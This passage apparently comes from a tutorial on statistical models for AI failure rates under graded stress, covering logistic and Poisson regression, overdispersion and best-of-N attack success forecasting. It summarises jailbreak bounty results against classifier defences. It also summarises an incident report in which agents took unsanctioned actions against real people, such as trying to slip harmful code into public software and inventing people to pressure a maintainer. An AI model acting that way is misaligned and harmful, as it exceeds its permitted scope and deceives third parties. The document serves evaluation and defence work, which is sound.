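An odds ratio of 2.7 raises a failure probability of 50% to 73%, a factor of only 1.46. Multiplying the 16.7% at level 3 by 2.7 would give 45% at level 4, which is ten points too high, and multiplying again would give more than 100%. It is usually better to report fitted probabilities at named levels, with the odds ratio as a supplement. A model with a log link estimates a ratio of rates directly.

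### Checking the fit

Software will fit a logistic curve to almost any set of counts, so the evaluator should compare the fitted counts with the observed ones. The *residual* at a level is the observed count minus the fitted count, divided by the binomial standard deviation, √(n·p(1 − p)). Residuals beyond about ±2 deserve attention, and so do patterns, such as negative residuals at both ends and positive ones in the middle. In the constructed data, the residual largest in magnitude is −0.14, at level 1.

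The *deviance* measures the misfit across all levels in one number. It is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model with a separate failure rate for each level and the fitted curve. With five levels and two parameters, the deviance of a correct model averages about 3 and exceeds 7.8 in 5% of experiments. For these data, the deviance is 141.6 for a flat line and 0.04 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve fits this closely because the counts are invented. With real data, even a correct model would give a deviance that small in only about one in 500 experiments.

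A small deviance doesn't prove that the curve is right, since a test on only five levels can miss substantial departures from it. A large deviance may come from clustered trials rather than a wrong curve. The cut-off of 7.8 is only approximate when a level has an expected count as low as 2.

A harder test is to leave out one level, refit the curve and predict the missing rate. The curve fitted without level 4 predicts a failure rate of 36% at that level, with an interval of 24% to 51%, and the observed rate is 35%. Leaving out an end level is a harder test than leaving out a middle one, because the curve has to extrapolate.

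### A good curve that predicts single trials badly

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, fitted this kind of curve to a real measure of pressure. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, for one-word answers but forbade the obvious word, for example by asking for the capital of France without using "Paris". Pressure was the probability that the model would produce that word when it was not forbidden. Rana sampled 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, 40,000 in all. The fitted slope was 2.76 in log-odds per unit of pressure, so each 0.1 increase in pressure multiplied the odds of using the forbidden word by 1.32.

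Rana sorted the prompts into five bins by pressure. The curve accounted for 93% of the variation between the five bins' average violation rates (R² = 0.93). On single answers, its *pseudo-R²* was only 0.165. The usual version of this measure, McFadden's, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a model with one constant rate.

These figures are consistent because averaging thousands of answers removes nearly all the chance variation, while a single answer is either a violation or not. A model that correctly gives a 44% chance of violation will still predict the next answer poorly. In the constructed data, the R² on the five rates is above 0.999, and the pseudo-R² is 0.19. For Rana's experiment, giving every prompt the published rate of its bin would describe the five averages perfectly but produce a pseudo-R² of only about 0.16. So a pseudo-R² of 0.165 is roughly what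 to expect for failure rates of this size, and doesn't mean the curve fits badly.

The R² of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fitted curve with two parameters almost always comes close to five rising points. The violation rates in the bins were 5.4%, 14.1%, 21.4%, 21.9% and 43.9%. The odds of a violation barely changed between the third and fourth bins and nearly tripled between the fourth and fifth, whereas a slope of 2.76 implies an increase by a factor of about 1.7 at each of these steps. Some of the discrepancy may be due to chance, because the third and fourth bins contain only 146 and 282 prompts.

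The confidence intervals show that prompts under the same pressure differ a lot in how often the model breaks the rule, which neither R² shows. Rana calculated the intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new set of prompts at random from the originals, with replacement, and recalculates the results. Each drawn prompt keeps all 16 of its answers, which is the right approach because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. In the highest bin, the interval is 41.3% to 46.7%. If the bin's 14,448 answers were independent, the interval would be 43.1% to 44.7%, less than a third as wide. The extra width reflects the differences between prompts, which Rana acknowledges. Because of these differences, the curve can predict the average rate for many prompts under the same pressure, but not the rate for a single prompt.

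The first version of Rana's paper resampled single answers instead, which treated repeats as independent. It reported a slope of 2.27 with an interval of 2.21 to 2.33, a quarter as wide as the current one (2.53 to 3.01). The new estimate is far outside the old interval, but treating repeats as independent was only part of the problem. Rana also corrected programming errors in the pressure measure and in how the prompts reached the model, which a confidence interval doesn't account for, and then reran everything.

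### Number, category or curve

How well the straight-line model fits depends on how the levels are numbered. If the levels were numbered 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the best logistic curve would have a deviance of 10.6. Its residuals would be negative at levels 0 and 1, positive at levels 2 and 3, and negative at level 4, and its estimate for level 0 would be 2.9% instead of 1.0%. Equal spacing clearly fits these data better, though another system might need different spacing.

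Entering stress as a category requires no assumption about the spacing or even the order of the levels. Each level gets its own parameter, so the fitted rates equal the observed ones, and their intervals are as wide as those computed from each row separately. The model can't estimate rates between levels, and a level without failures has no finite logit. The deviance compares this model with the straight line, so a small deviance means that the category model's three extra parameters barely improve the fit.

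A monotone curve assumes only that more stress never lowers the failure probability. Where the observed rate falls as stress rises, the simplest version averages the neighbouring levels. If the counts had been 5 at level 0 and 2 at level 1, it would have given both levels 7 failures in 400, or 1.75%. This is sensible when the order of the levels is secure. Otherwise, the evaluator should look at the unconstrained rates first, because a reversal may be informative. Kutomanov at first found that GPT-4o mini made fewer errors when a text contained more distinct words, which seemed the wrong way round. A monotone curve would have hidden this reversal. The texts had a fixed length, so more distinct words meant fewer repetitions of each, and the variable was measuring both.

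With many levels, the evaluator can use a spline, a flexible curve made of short polynomial pieces. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did so with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. The usual analysis models the logit of success as a straight line in the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a monotone spline, with the same shape for all 26 systems, and fitted it to 228 tasks. The spline was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which the straight line did not show. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for the systems, even though they took people very different times.

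To check that the spline wasn't merely following noise, they used it to predict results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, though the advantage came largely from systems in the affected range. Five stress levels are too few to fit a spline, and can support only about as much curvature as a single extra term in x² provides.

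### The stress level at a given failure rate

Often the evaluator wants to read the curve the other way and find the stress level at which the system fails with probability q. Solving the equation for x gives

x_q = (logit(q) − a) / b

For q = 10% this is (−2.20 + 4.60)/1.00 = 2.41. The delta method approximates its standard error as the standard error of the fitted logit at that point divided by the slope. This gives a standard error of 0.13 and a 95% interval from 2.15 to 2.66. Another way to get an interval is to find where the upper and lower limits of the fitted curve cross 10%, which gives 2.11 to 2.64 and tends to be more reliable when the slope is poorly known.

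The failure probability therefore passes 10% between the deadline and the claim of authority. The level 2 row alone left that in doubt, but the fitted curve's interval at that level has an upper limit of 9.2%. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), whose *HiBayES* framework starts from the same binomial equation, point out that a score of 24.9% is hardly safe if 25.1% counts as dangerous. For decisions near a limit, the evaluator should use the interval rather than the point estimate.

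The same formula gives a 50% point of 4.61, with a standard error of 0.18. This estimate is much less reliable than its standard error suggests, because the evaluator tested nothing above level 4. Kutomanov labels such values as extrapolations, which is good practice.

An inverse estimate also holds only for the conditions in which the curve was measured. Kutomanov's test gave GPT-4o mini a list of rules such as "replace lake with stone" and a text of random words. The model could apply about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy when little else made the task hard, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

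METR's "time horizon" is an inverse estimate too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) writes the logistic model with the 50% point as one of its parameters. In the notation used here, that is

logit(p) = b · (x − x₅₀)

This is the same curve as before, but the software now reports x₅₀ and its standard error directly.

Because the formula divides by b, thresholds are sensitive to the slope. Lowering the logit by 0.7, which roughly halves the odds of failure, raises every threshold by 0.7 levels if b is 1 and by 1.4 levels if b is 0.5. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on workplace tasks, shows the same effect in a diagram where one small improvement produces very different gains in task length. Where the curve is flat, thresholds are also sensitive to its assumed shape. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline, some systems' 50% horizons moved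 outside the 95% intervals that METR had published, because METR had calculated those intervals assuming a straight line.

We can also estimate the threshold directly from the observed rates, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do when they report how much compute an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. In the constructed data, a straight line between 7% at level 2 and 17% at level 3 crosses 10% at level 2.30. This method doesn't require a logistic curve, but it uses only the two neighbouring levels and can't estimate thresholds outside the tested range.

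### Floors and ceilings

The logistic curve runs from 0 to 100%, and some systems will do neither. A fault unrelated to pressure may cause failures at every level. In other scenarios failure may be impossible, for instance because the assistant has no access to customer records. A floor L and a ceiling U allow for both:

p(x) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^−(a + b·x))

Toxicologists need the same formula because some insects die without any poison and others are immune. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes software that can estimate the lower and upper limits or fix them at known values.

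An imperfect judge produces limits of this kind. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, as in the earlier example, the average failure rate it reports can't go below 2% or above 90%. In the constructed example, fitting an ordinary logistic curve to the judge's average rates without these limits gives a slope of 0.77 instead of 1.00 and an odds ratio of 2.2 instead of 2.7. Setting L = 0.02 and U = 0.90 restores the original slope.

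Estimating the limits from the stress data is much harder. The highest observed rate here is 35%, so the data contain almost no information about a ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 50% still fits extremely well, with a deviance of 0.8, but it predicts a failure rate of 48% at level 6, where the ordinary curve predicts 80%. The evaluator can choose between the two curves only by testing at higher stress or by knowing independently how many scenarios can't fail.

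### Comparing two systems

Suppose a developer patches the assistant, and the new version fails 24 times in 200 at level 3, compared with 34 times in 200 for the original. The odds ratio is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 1.17. If the patch did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time, so the results at this level alone don't establish whether the patch helped.

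The other levels can help. Here are invented results for two patches that perform identically at level 3.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 14 | 34 | 70 | 125 |
| Patch A | 1 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 54 | 92 |
| Patch B | 2 | 5 | 14 | 24 | 70 | 115 |

The evaluator fits both versions together, with g = 0 for the original and g = 1 for the patched one:

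logit(p) = a + b·x + s·g + k·g·x

The last term is the *interaction*, and k is the difference between the two slopes. If k is zero, the curves are parallel on the logit scale, and s describes the whole difference between them. For patch A, k is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.15, so there is no sign of a change in slope. With that term removed, s is −0.39 with a standard error of 0.15. The patch cuts the odds of failure by about a third at every level (odds ratio 0.67, interval 0.50 to 0.91), equivalent to moving the curve 0.39 levels to the right. The estimated improvement is the same as at level 3 alone, but it is now hard to attribute to chance.

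Patch B gives s = −0.11 with a standard error of 0.15. It may have fixed only the attacks used at level 3, or the original may have failed more often there by chance. Neither s nor k can represent an improvement at a single level, so the evaluator has to look at the residuals. The level 3 residual from patch B's own curve is −1.3, which is unremarkable. The obvious next step would be to run more trials at that level with new wordings.

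If k is not zero, the difference between the two systems depends on the stress level. With s = −1.0 and k = 0.4, for example, the second system has the steeper curve and is safer below level 2.5 but less safe above it. In this model s is the difference at level 0 only, so it would change if the evaluator numbered the levels from 1 to 5. Software often labels s the "main effect", which can lead people to mistake it for an average difference.

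When slopes differ, the evaluator should compare the systems at a stress level or failure probability chosen beforehand, as toxicologists routinely do. *Variation in anthelmintic responses are driven by genetic differences*, a study of deworming drugs, gave each strain of worm its own slope and compared the strains at the dose that produced 10% of the full effect.

Failing to find an interaction doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. For patch A, the interval for k runs from about −0.28 to 0.30, so the curve could be noticeably steeper or flatter. A shared slope may still predict better, because the estimates of each system's own slope are very noisy. On METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that the logistic model with one slope for all systems outperformed the model with separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

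## Fitting counts and rates with Poisson regression

A binomial model suits a short session in which the customer-service assistant either reveals another customer's data or doesn't. It is less suitable for an AI agent that works for hours, because the agent can fail several times in one run and has more opportunity to fail in an eight-hour run than in a ten-minute one. Scoring each run 0 or 1 would treat a run with one leak the same as a run with fifty. A count model keeps the number of failures and relates it to the exposure, the amount of opportunity to fail, which gives an event rate.

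Suppose the evaluator runs a second experiment, in which the assistant works long shifts and can leak data any number of times. Shifts under heavy pressure take more staff time, so the evaluator runs fewer hours at the higher pressure levels.

| Stress level | Hours | Customer messages | Leaks | Leaks per hour | Leaks per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
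| 1 | 80 | 2,000 | 7 | 0.09 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.18 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.32 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 500 | 8 | 0.80 | 16.0 |

The number of leaks barely rises after level 1, but leaks per hour rise twentyfold from bottom to top.

### The model and its offset

Poisson regression describes the count y_i in row i, with exposure t_i, as

y_i ~ Poisson(t_i · λ_i)

log(λ_i) = a + b·x_i

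Here λ_i is the event rate, and its logarithm is linear in the stress level. Each extra level multiplies the rate by e^b, the rate ratio. The expected count is t_i · λ_i, so its logarithm is log(t_i) + a + b·x_i. The term log(t_i) is the *offset*, an explanatory variable whose coefficient the software fixes at 1.

The log-likelihood is Σ [y_i · (a + b·x_i) − t_i · e^(a + b·x_i)] plus a constant. As with the logit, the best-fitting curve matches the total number of leaks (36) and their average stress level (2.25). With hours as the exposure, the model estimates 0.041 leaks per hour at level 0 and a rate ratio of 2.07 per level, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.7. An evaluator who forgot the offset would get a ratio of 1.13, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.43, and might conclude that stress hardly matters.

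Fixing the coefficient at 1 assumes that twice the hours produce twice the leaks. That can be wrong, for example if the assistant forgets its instructions late in a long shift. The evaluator can check this by letting the software estimate the coefficient of log(t), provided that shifts at the same stress level differ in length. A coefficient clearly above 1 means that long shifts have more leaks per hour than short ones.

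### Choosing the unit of exposure

Using messages instead of hours as the exposure lowers the rate ratio from 2.07 to 1.64, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.1. Both ratios are correct, but they differ because customers send 20 messages an hour at level 0 and 50 at level 4, so part of the hourly increase comes from the extra messages. The per-message ratio isolates the change in how the assistant handles each message, while the hourly ratio is more useful for predicting leaks per day of service.

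The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems run for ten hours each. System A answers 1,000 messages and leaks 6 times, and system B answers 3,000 and leaks 9 times. A has the lower leak rate per hour, but B has the lower leak rate per message.

Hong and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in use cycles for AI systems in general, calls to the algorithm for software components, and miles for self-driving cars. For language models, a unit that the system under test can't inflate, such as tasks assigned or messages received, is safer than tokens. Token counts are convenient because the logs already contain them, but a system can lower its failure rate per token just by writing more.

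### Vulnerabilities per million queries

Researchers often report rates when failures are rare and attackers make many attempts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of an Anthropic defence that uses classifiers to monitor conversations and block dangerous content. Outside red-teamers competed for bounties by trying to extract information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The vulnerability counts and query totals below come from the paper, and the exact Poisson intervals are calculated from them.

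| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The exact Poisson interval works like the exact binomial one, but it bounds the expected count instead of p. For a single observed event, it runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by 198,000 queries gives a range from about one vulnerability in 8 million queries to one in 36,000.

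Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production system's rate as the lowest of any technique the company has evaluated. Its estimated rate is the lowest, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the production and last-generation systems had the same true rate, the production system would have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Anthropic also credits the exchange classifier with cutting successful attempts by more than half. The ratio of the two rates is 2.1, but its exact interval is about 0.5 to 19.

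The last two systems also faced different pressure, because Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers test questions and scoring guides, replaced four of the eight target questions, and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. These changes may well have made the later tests harder to withstand. Bounty hunters found no attack on the two-stage system that answered all the questions in such detail, but experts outside the programme found universal attacks on it using automated tools and a lot of effort. A vulnerability rate therefore depends on the particular group of attackers as well as the defence.

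The number of queries also depends on which users are included. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A looser filter would have added queries and lowered the rate without any change in the defence.

The production system also underwent an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, which gives one vulnerability per 1,736 hours, with an interval from one in about 69,000 hours to one in 312. Hours are harder to count than queries. For an earlier bounty programme, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated 4,720 hours with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The evaluator can include this uncertainty by adding variances on the log scale:

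variance of log(rate) ≈ 1/y + variance of log(exposure)

The interval for the earlier programme implies a variance of about 0.06 for the log exposure. With one vulnerability, 1/y is 1, so the error in the hours hardly matters. With 16, the two sources of error would be about equal.

### A log link for pass/fail data

When failures are rare, we can also fit a Poisson model to the original 1,000 pass/fail trials, treating the 200 trials at each level as the exposure. The binomial log-likelihood for y failures in n trials is y·log(p) + (n − y)·log(1 − p), plus a constant. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p and n − y is close to n, so the expression is close to y·log(p) − np. Up to a constant, this is the Poisson log-likelihood with an expected count of np.

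On the constructed data, the Poisson model gives a rate ratio of 2.33 per level, compared with the logit model's odds ratio of 2.7. Its fitted failure rates are 1.2%, 2.9%, 6.7%, 15.5% and 36.2%, all within 1.5 percentage points of the observed rates. Above the tested range, it predicts 84% at level 5 and an impossible 195% at level 6, because the log link does not cap the failure rate at 100%.

The two ratios differ mainly because of level 4, where failures are no longer rare. The failure probability p can't keep growing by the same factor as it approaches 1, so high-stress data pull the estimated rate ratio down. Without level 4, the rate ratio rises to 2.56 and the odds ratio only to 2.77. A rate ratio from pass/fail trials therefore depends on the range of stress levels tested, and the evaluator should report that range with it.

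The Poisson model also gives standard errors that are too large for these data, including the 0.092 for b, because the variance of a pass/fail count is 1 − p times the Poisson variance.

### Ratios of probabilities

Evaluators may still want a ratio of probabilities, because it is easier to explain than an odds ratio. At level 3, the patched assistant failed 24 times in 200 and the original failed 34 times, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. Most readers will find it clearer that the patched version failed 0.71 times as often. Two methods give such ratios with suitable standard errors.

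The *log-binomial model* keeps the binomial distribution and uses a log link, log(p) = a + b·x. It gives a ratio of 2.31 per level on the constructed data, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.7. The fitted probability must stay below 1 at every tested level, and software often fails to find a solution when the highest fitted probability is close to 1.

*Poisson regression with robust errors* avoids this difficulty. The evaluator fits the ordinary Poisson model, keeps its estimate of b, and replaces the assumed variance with the squared errors actually observed:

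variance of b ≈ Σ (y_j − p_j)² · (x_j − x̄)² / [Σ p_j · (x_j − x̄)²]²

The sums run over single trials, y_j is 0 or 1, p_j is the fitted probability, and x̄ is the average stress level of the failures, 3.32. The standard error falls from 0.092 to 0.082, and the interval for the rate ratio of 2.33 narrows from 1.9–2.8 to 2.0–2.7. For the patch, the same method gives an interval of 0.43–1.15, so there is still no clear evidence of improvement at level 3 alone.

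Robust standard errors correct the uncertainty estimates but don't change the fitted curve, so the model still predicts a failure rate of 195% at level 6. Both methods are for comparing failure rates within the tested range.

### From a rate to at least one failure

The *complementary log-log link* gives a rate ratio and keeps probabilities below 100%. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate λ during a session of length t. The chance of no failure is e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one is

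p = 1 − e^(−λt)

Rearranging gives −log(1 − p) = λt. If log(λ) = a + b·x as before, taking logarithms again gives

log(−log(1 − p)) = a + b·x + log(t)

Although the model describes pass/fail data, e^b is the ratio of the underlying failure rates. The model accounts for differences in session length with the same offset as Poisson regression. It is the natural choice when an evaluator knows only whether each session contained a failure but wants to draw conclusions about the failure rate.

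On the constructed data, the rate ratio is 2.50 per level. The fit also predicts that doubling session length would raise p from 6.8% to 13.1% at level 2 and from 36% to 59% at level 4. The prediction holds only if the failure rate stays constant within a session, which evaluators should doubt if the pressure builds up or the assistant becomes more resistant after its first refusal.

| Model | Factor per level | 95% interval | Level 0 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
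|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.7 (odds) | 2.2 to 3.3 | 1.0% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Complementary log-log | 2.5 (rate) | 2.1 to 3.0 | 1.1% | 36% | 67% | 94% |
| Poisson, robust errors | 2.3 (rate) | 2.0 to 2.7 | 1.2% | 36% | 84% | 195% |
| Log-binomial | 2.3 (probability) | 2.0 to 2.7 | 1.3% | 36% | 83% | 191% |

The deviances of the three binomial models are 0.04, 0.24 and 0.65, all far below the cut-off of 7.8, so we can't tell from the data which link is right. An evaluator has to choose the link based on the meaning of the data and the question, and should treat any prediction above level 4 as a consequence of that choice.

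### More variation than the Poisson model allows

Counts from long runs usually vary more than a Poisson model allows, a problem called *overdispersion*. Suppose the ten hours at level 4 of the second experiment were ten one-hour shifts, and all eight leaks occurred in two of them, five in one and three in the other. The *dispersion statistic* compares the observed variation with the Poisson variance:

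φ = [Σ (y_i − μ_i)² / μ_i] / (number of counts − number of parameters)

Here each μ_i is 0.8 and the sum is 34.5, so φ is 34.5/9 = 3.8. A value near 1 would be consistent with a Poisson model. The evaluator has to calculate φ from separate shifts, because totaling the leaks by level, as in the table above, hides the clustering.

The simplest remedy, *quasi-Poisson* regression, keeps the estimates and multiplies their standard errors by √φ. For level 4 alone, the interval for the leak rate widens from 0.4–1.6 per hour to 0.2–3.1 per hour. Even the wider interval is rough, because φ is estimated from only ten shifts.

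This correction changes how self-driving car companies compare. California requires companies that test these cars to report *disengagements*, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They used monthly mileage as the exposure and the calendar month in place of a stress level. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles, while Zoox had 58 disengagements and the highest rate, 0.593 per thousand miles.

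Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month (slope −0.021, Poisson standard error 0.011). Correcting for overdispersion (φ = 2.03) raised the standard error to 0.016 and left no clear evidence of a decline. The declines of 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI remained clear after the correction.

Min and colleagues had earlier reached a more favourable view of Waymo from the same records. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, they modelled each vehicle separately, with a failure rate at time t of

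λ_i(t) = λ_0(t) · m_i(t)

where m_i(t) is the vehicle's daily mileage and λ_0(t) is a baseline rate per mile that can rise or fall over time. This *recurrent-event model* is a continuous-time version of Poisson regression with an offset. The fitted baseline suggested that both Waymo and Cruise were improving. Monthly company totals discard the differences between vehicles, so the disagreement may come from the coarser data as well as from the wider standard errors. Both analyses also depend on the drivers, who can take over when nothing is wrong or fail to notice a hazard.

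### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to slip harmful code into publicly used software and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change.

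The average was 19/122 = 0.156 actions per run. Under a Poisson model with that mean, the chance of at least one action in a run is 1 − e^(−0.156) = 14.4%, so we would expect about 18 affected runs, compared with the 10 observed.

Part of the discrepancy comes from pooling seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 2 actions in 35 runs, and both occurred in the same run. By subtraction, 9 of the Mythos 5 runs were affected, and the other five models had no such actions in their 44 runs. Giving each model its own Poisson rate lowers the expected number of affected runs only to 16. If the 17 Mythos 5 actions had fallen at random among its 43 runs, the chance that they would affect nine or fewer runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

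AISI found from the transcripts that the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent, possibly the same one, also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions are therefore far from independent, and even the 10 runs are not fully independent. The share of affected runs, 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, is a better summary than actions per run, and it depends less on how investigators divide one campaign into actions.

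### Runs that differ and runs that cannot fail

A *negative binomial* model allows for such clustering by giving each run its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. If the mean count is μ, the variance is μ + αμ², where α measures how much the rates differ. The share of runs without failures is (1 + αμ)^(−1/α). For Mythos 5, μ is 0.395 and 34 of the 43 runs (79%) had no unsanctioned action, which implies an α of 4.1 and a variance about 2.6 times the mean.

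A *zero-inflated* Poisson model assumes instead that a share π of runs can't fail, while failure counts in the rest follow a Poisson distribution with mean m. The share of runs without failures is then π + (1 − π)·e^(−m). For Mythos 5, this gives π = 73% and m = 1.44.

Both models match the average and the number of unaffected runs exactly, but they imply different things about the agent. Taken literally, the zero-inflated model implies that nearly three-quarters of the runs were immune, which nothing in the incident supports. The negative binomial doesn't show that runs differed in their tendency to fail, because the same distribution arises when every run has the same tendency but failures come in bursts.

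It is better to look for known causes first. In some of the runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, although AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions. The regression should include whether the prompt was faulty as an explanatory variable. Similarly, if the customer-service assistant has no access to customer records in some scenarios, the evaluator should exclude those scenarios or report them separately, rather than use a model to estimate how many there are.

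### Counting failures while the system changes

Reliability researchers have also used count models to study AI systems under graded attack. In one experiment, whose data are in Zheng and colleagues' public repository, DR-AIR, Faddi and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50,000 labelled pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. They then distorted other pictures by amounts between 0 and 1, using two methods that look for the pixel changes most likely to cause an error. They counted the misclassified pictures, retrained the classifier on the distorted pictures and repeated the cycle about 30 times.

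Their model comes from software testing, where engineers find and remove bugs over successive rounds. It assumes a fixed total of ω failures to discover. The chance that a failure still undiscovered appears in round l is

p_l = 1 − (1 − h_l)^(exp(β·x_l))

Here h_l is a baseline chance and x_l contains the strength of the distortion, the mix of attack methods and other settings. Applying the complementary log-log transformation gives log(−log(1 − h_l)) + β·x_l, so the model uses the same link as before, with a separate baseline for each round. Pan and colleagues fitted several versions to 90% of the data and used them to predict the rest. They report that the model described the failures better when it included the attack settings and the learning rate.

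The assumption of a fixed total is reasonable for bugs that stay repaired. It is harder to justify for a classifier, since retraining can create new errors and an attacker can always distort another picture. The classifier also changes after every round, so the coefficient for distortion strength averages over many versions. To estimate a stress curve for one version, the experimenters would have to test it at every strength before retraining.

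## Repeated attempts and rising pressure within one run

So far, each trial has been one attempt at a fixed stress level in a fresh run. But attackers seldom stop after one attempt, and a manager whose deadline is slipping tends to write again, more sharply. An evaluator can imitate the attacker by allowing N attempts on each scenario, or imitate the manager by raising the pressure within a run until the system fails. In both designs, the scenarios most likely to cause failure drop out early, so later results describe scenarios that are less likely to cause it.

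### At least one success in N attempts

*ASR@N* is the share of scenarios on which an attacker succeeds at least once in N attempts. If attempts are independent and all have the same success probability p, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − p)^N, so

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At level 3 of the constructed data set, p is 17% and the formula gives an ASR@10 of 84%. The evaluator doesn't need the formula here, because each scenario has ten trials at that level, so ASR@10 is just the share of the 20 scenarios with at least one failure. The row total isn't enough to calculate that share, since the 34 failures could come from as few as four scenarios or from all 20, which puts ASR@10 anywhere between 20% and 100%.

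Repeating an unchanged request can raise the measured attack success rate. In their main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none of their three judges recorded a success. They then sampled 100 answers to each request and counted a request as broken if at least one answer was judged a success. By this measure (ASR@100), the language-model judge found half of the requests broken, and the check for refusal phrases found all of them broken. Some of this may be judge error, since a false alarm rate of 0.7% per answer is enough to produce an ASR@100 of 50%.

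The formula also assumes that every scenario has the same p. When p varies across scenarios, the formula overstates ASR@N. Because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, its average over the scenarios is higher than its value at the average p, so more scenarios go N attempts without a successful attack than the formula predicts.

A beta distribution shows how large the error can be. It covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average p is 1%, but about half of the scenarios have a p below 0.01% and about 6% have a p above 5%.

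| Attempts | ASR@N if every scenario has p = 1% | ASR@N if p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |

### Where the second column comes from

A scenario with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. To get the share of all scenarios that survive, we average this over the beta distribution, whose density is p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β). The constant B(α, β) makes the density integrate to 1. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

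surviving share = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Written as a product, this gives

ASR@N = 1 − [β/(α + β)] · [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] · … · [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a scenario that has survived so far. After j failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is therefore α/(α + β + j). In the example, this chance is 1% on the first attempt and 0.09% on the hundredth. The hundredth attempt is as strong as the first, but earlier attempts have already broken most of the scenarios it would have broken.

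When N is large, the surviving share is close to C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law, and α determines how fast the share falls. With α = 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the surviving share by only about a fifth, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many. With the same p of 1% in every case, 69 more attempts would halve it.

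### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this result into a forecasting method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They consider an attacker who sends many random variations of a harmful request and keeps the first one that works. The evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable.

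They offer three ways to get from there to ASR@N. The *plug-in* estimator puts α and β into the power law. The *fit* estimator ignores the individual requests and extends a straight line through the observed values of log(−log ASR@n) against log n, a pattern that Hughes and colleagues had noticed in 2024. The *anchored* estimator starts from the observed ASR@n and uses only α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

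With an ASR@100 of 22% and α = 0.1, this predicts an ASR@1000 of 38%, compared with 37% from the exact beta calculation. The anchored version did best in most of the paper's tests, probably because it relies on the beta distribution only for how quickly the remaining requests break.

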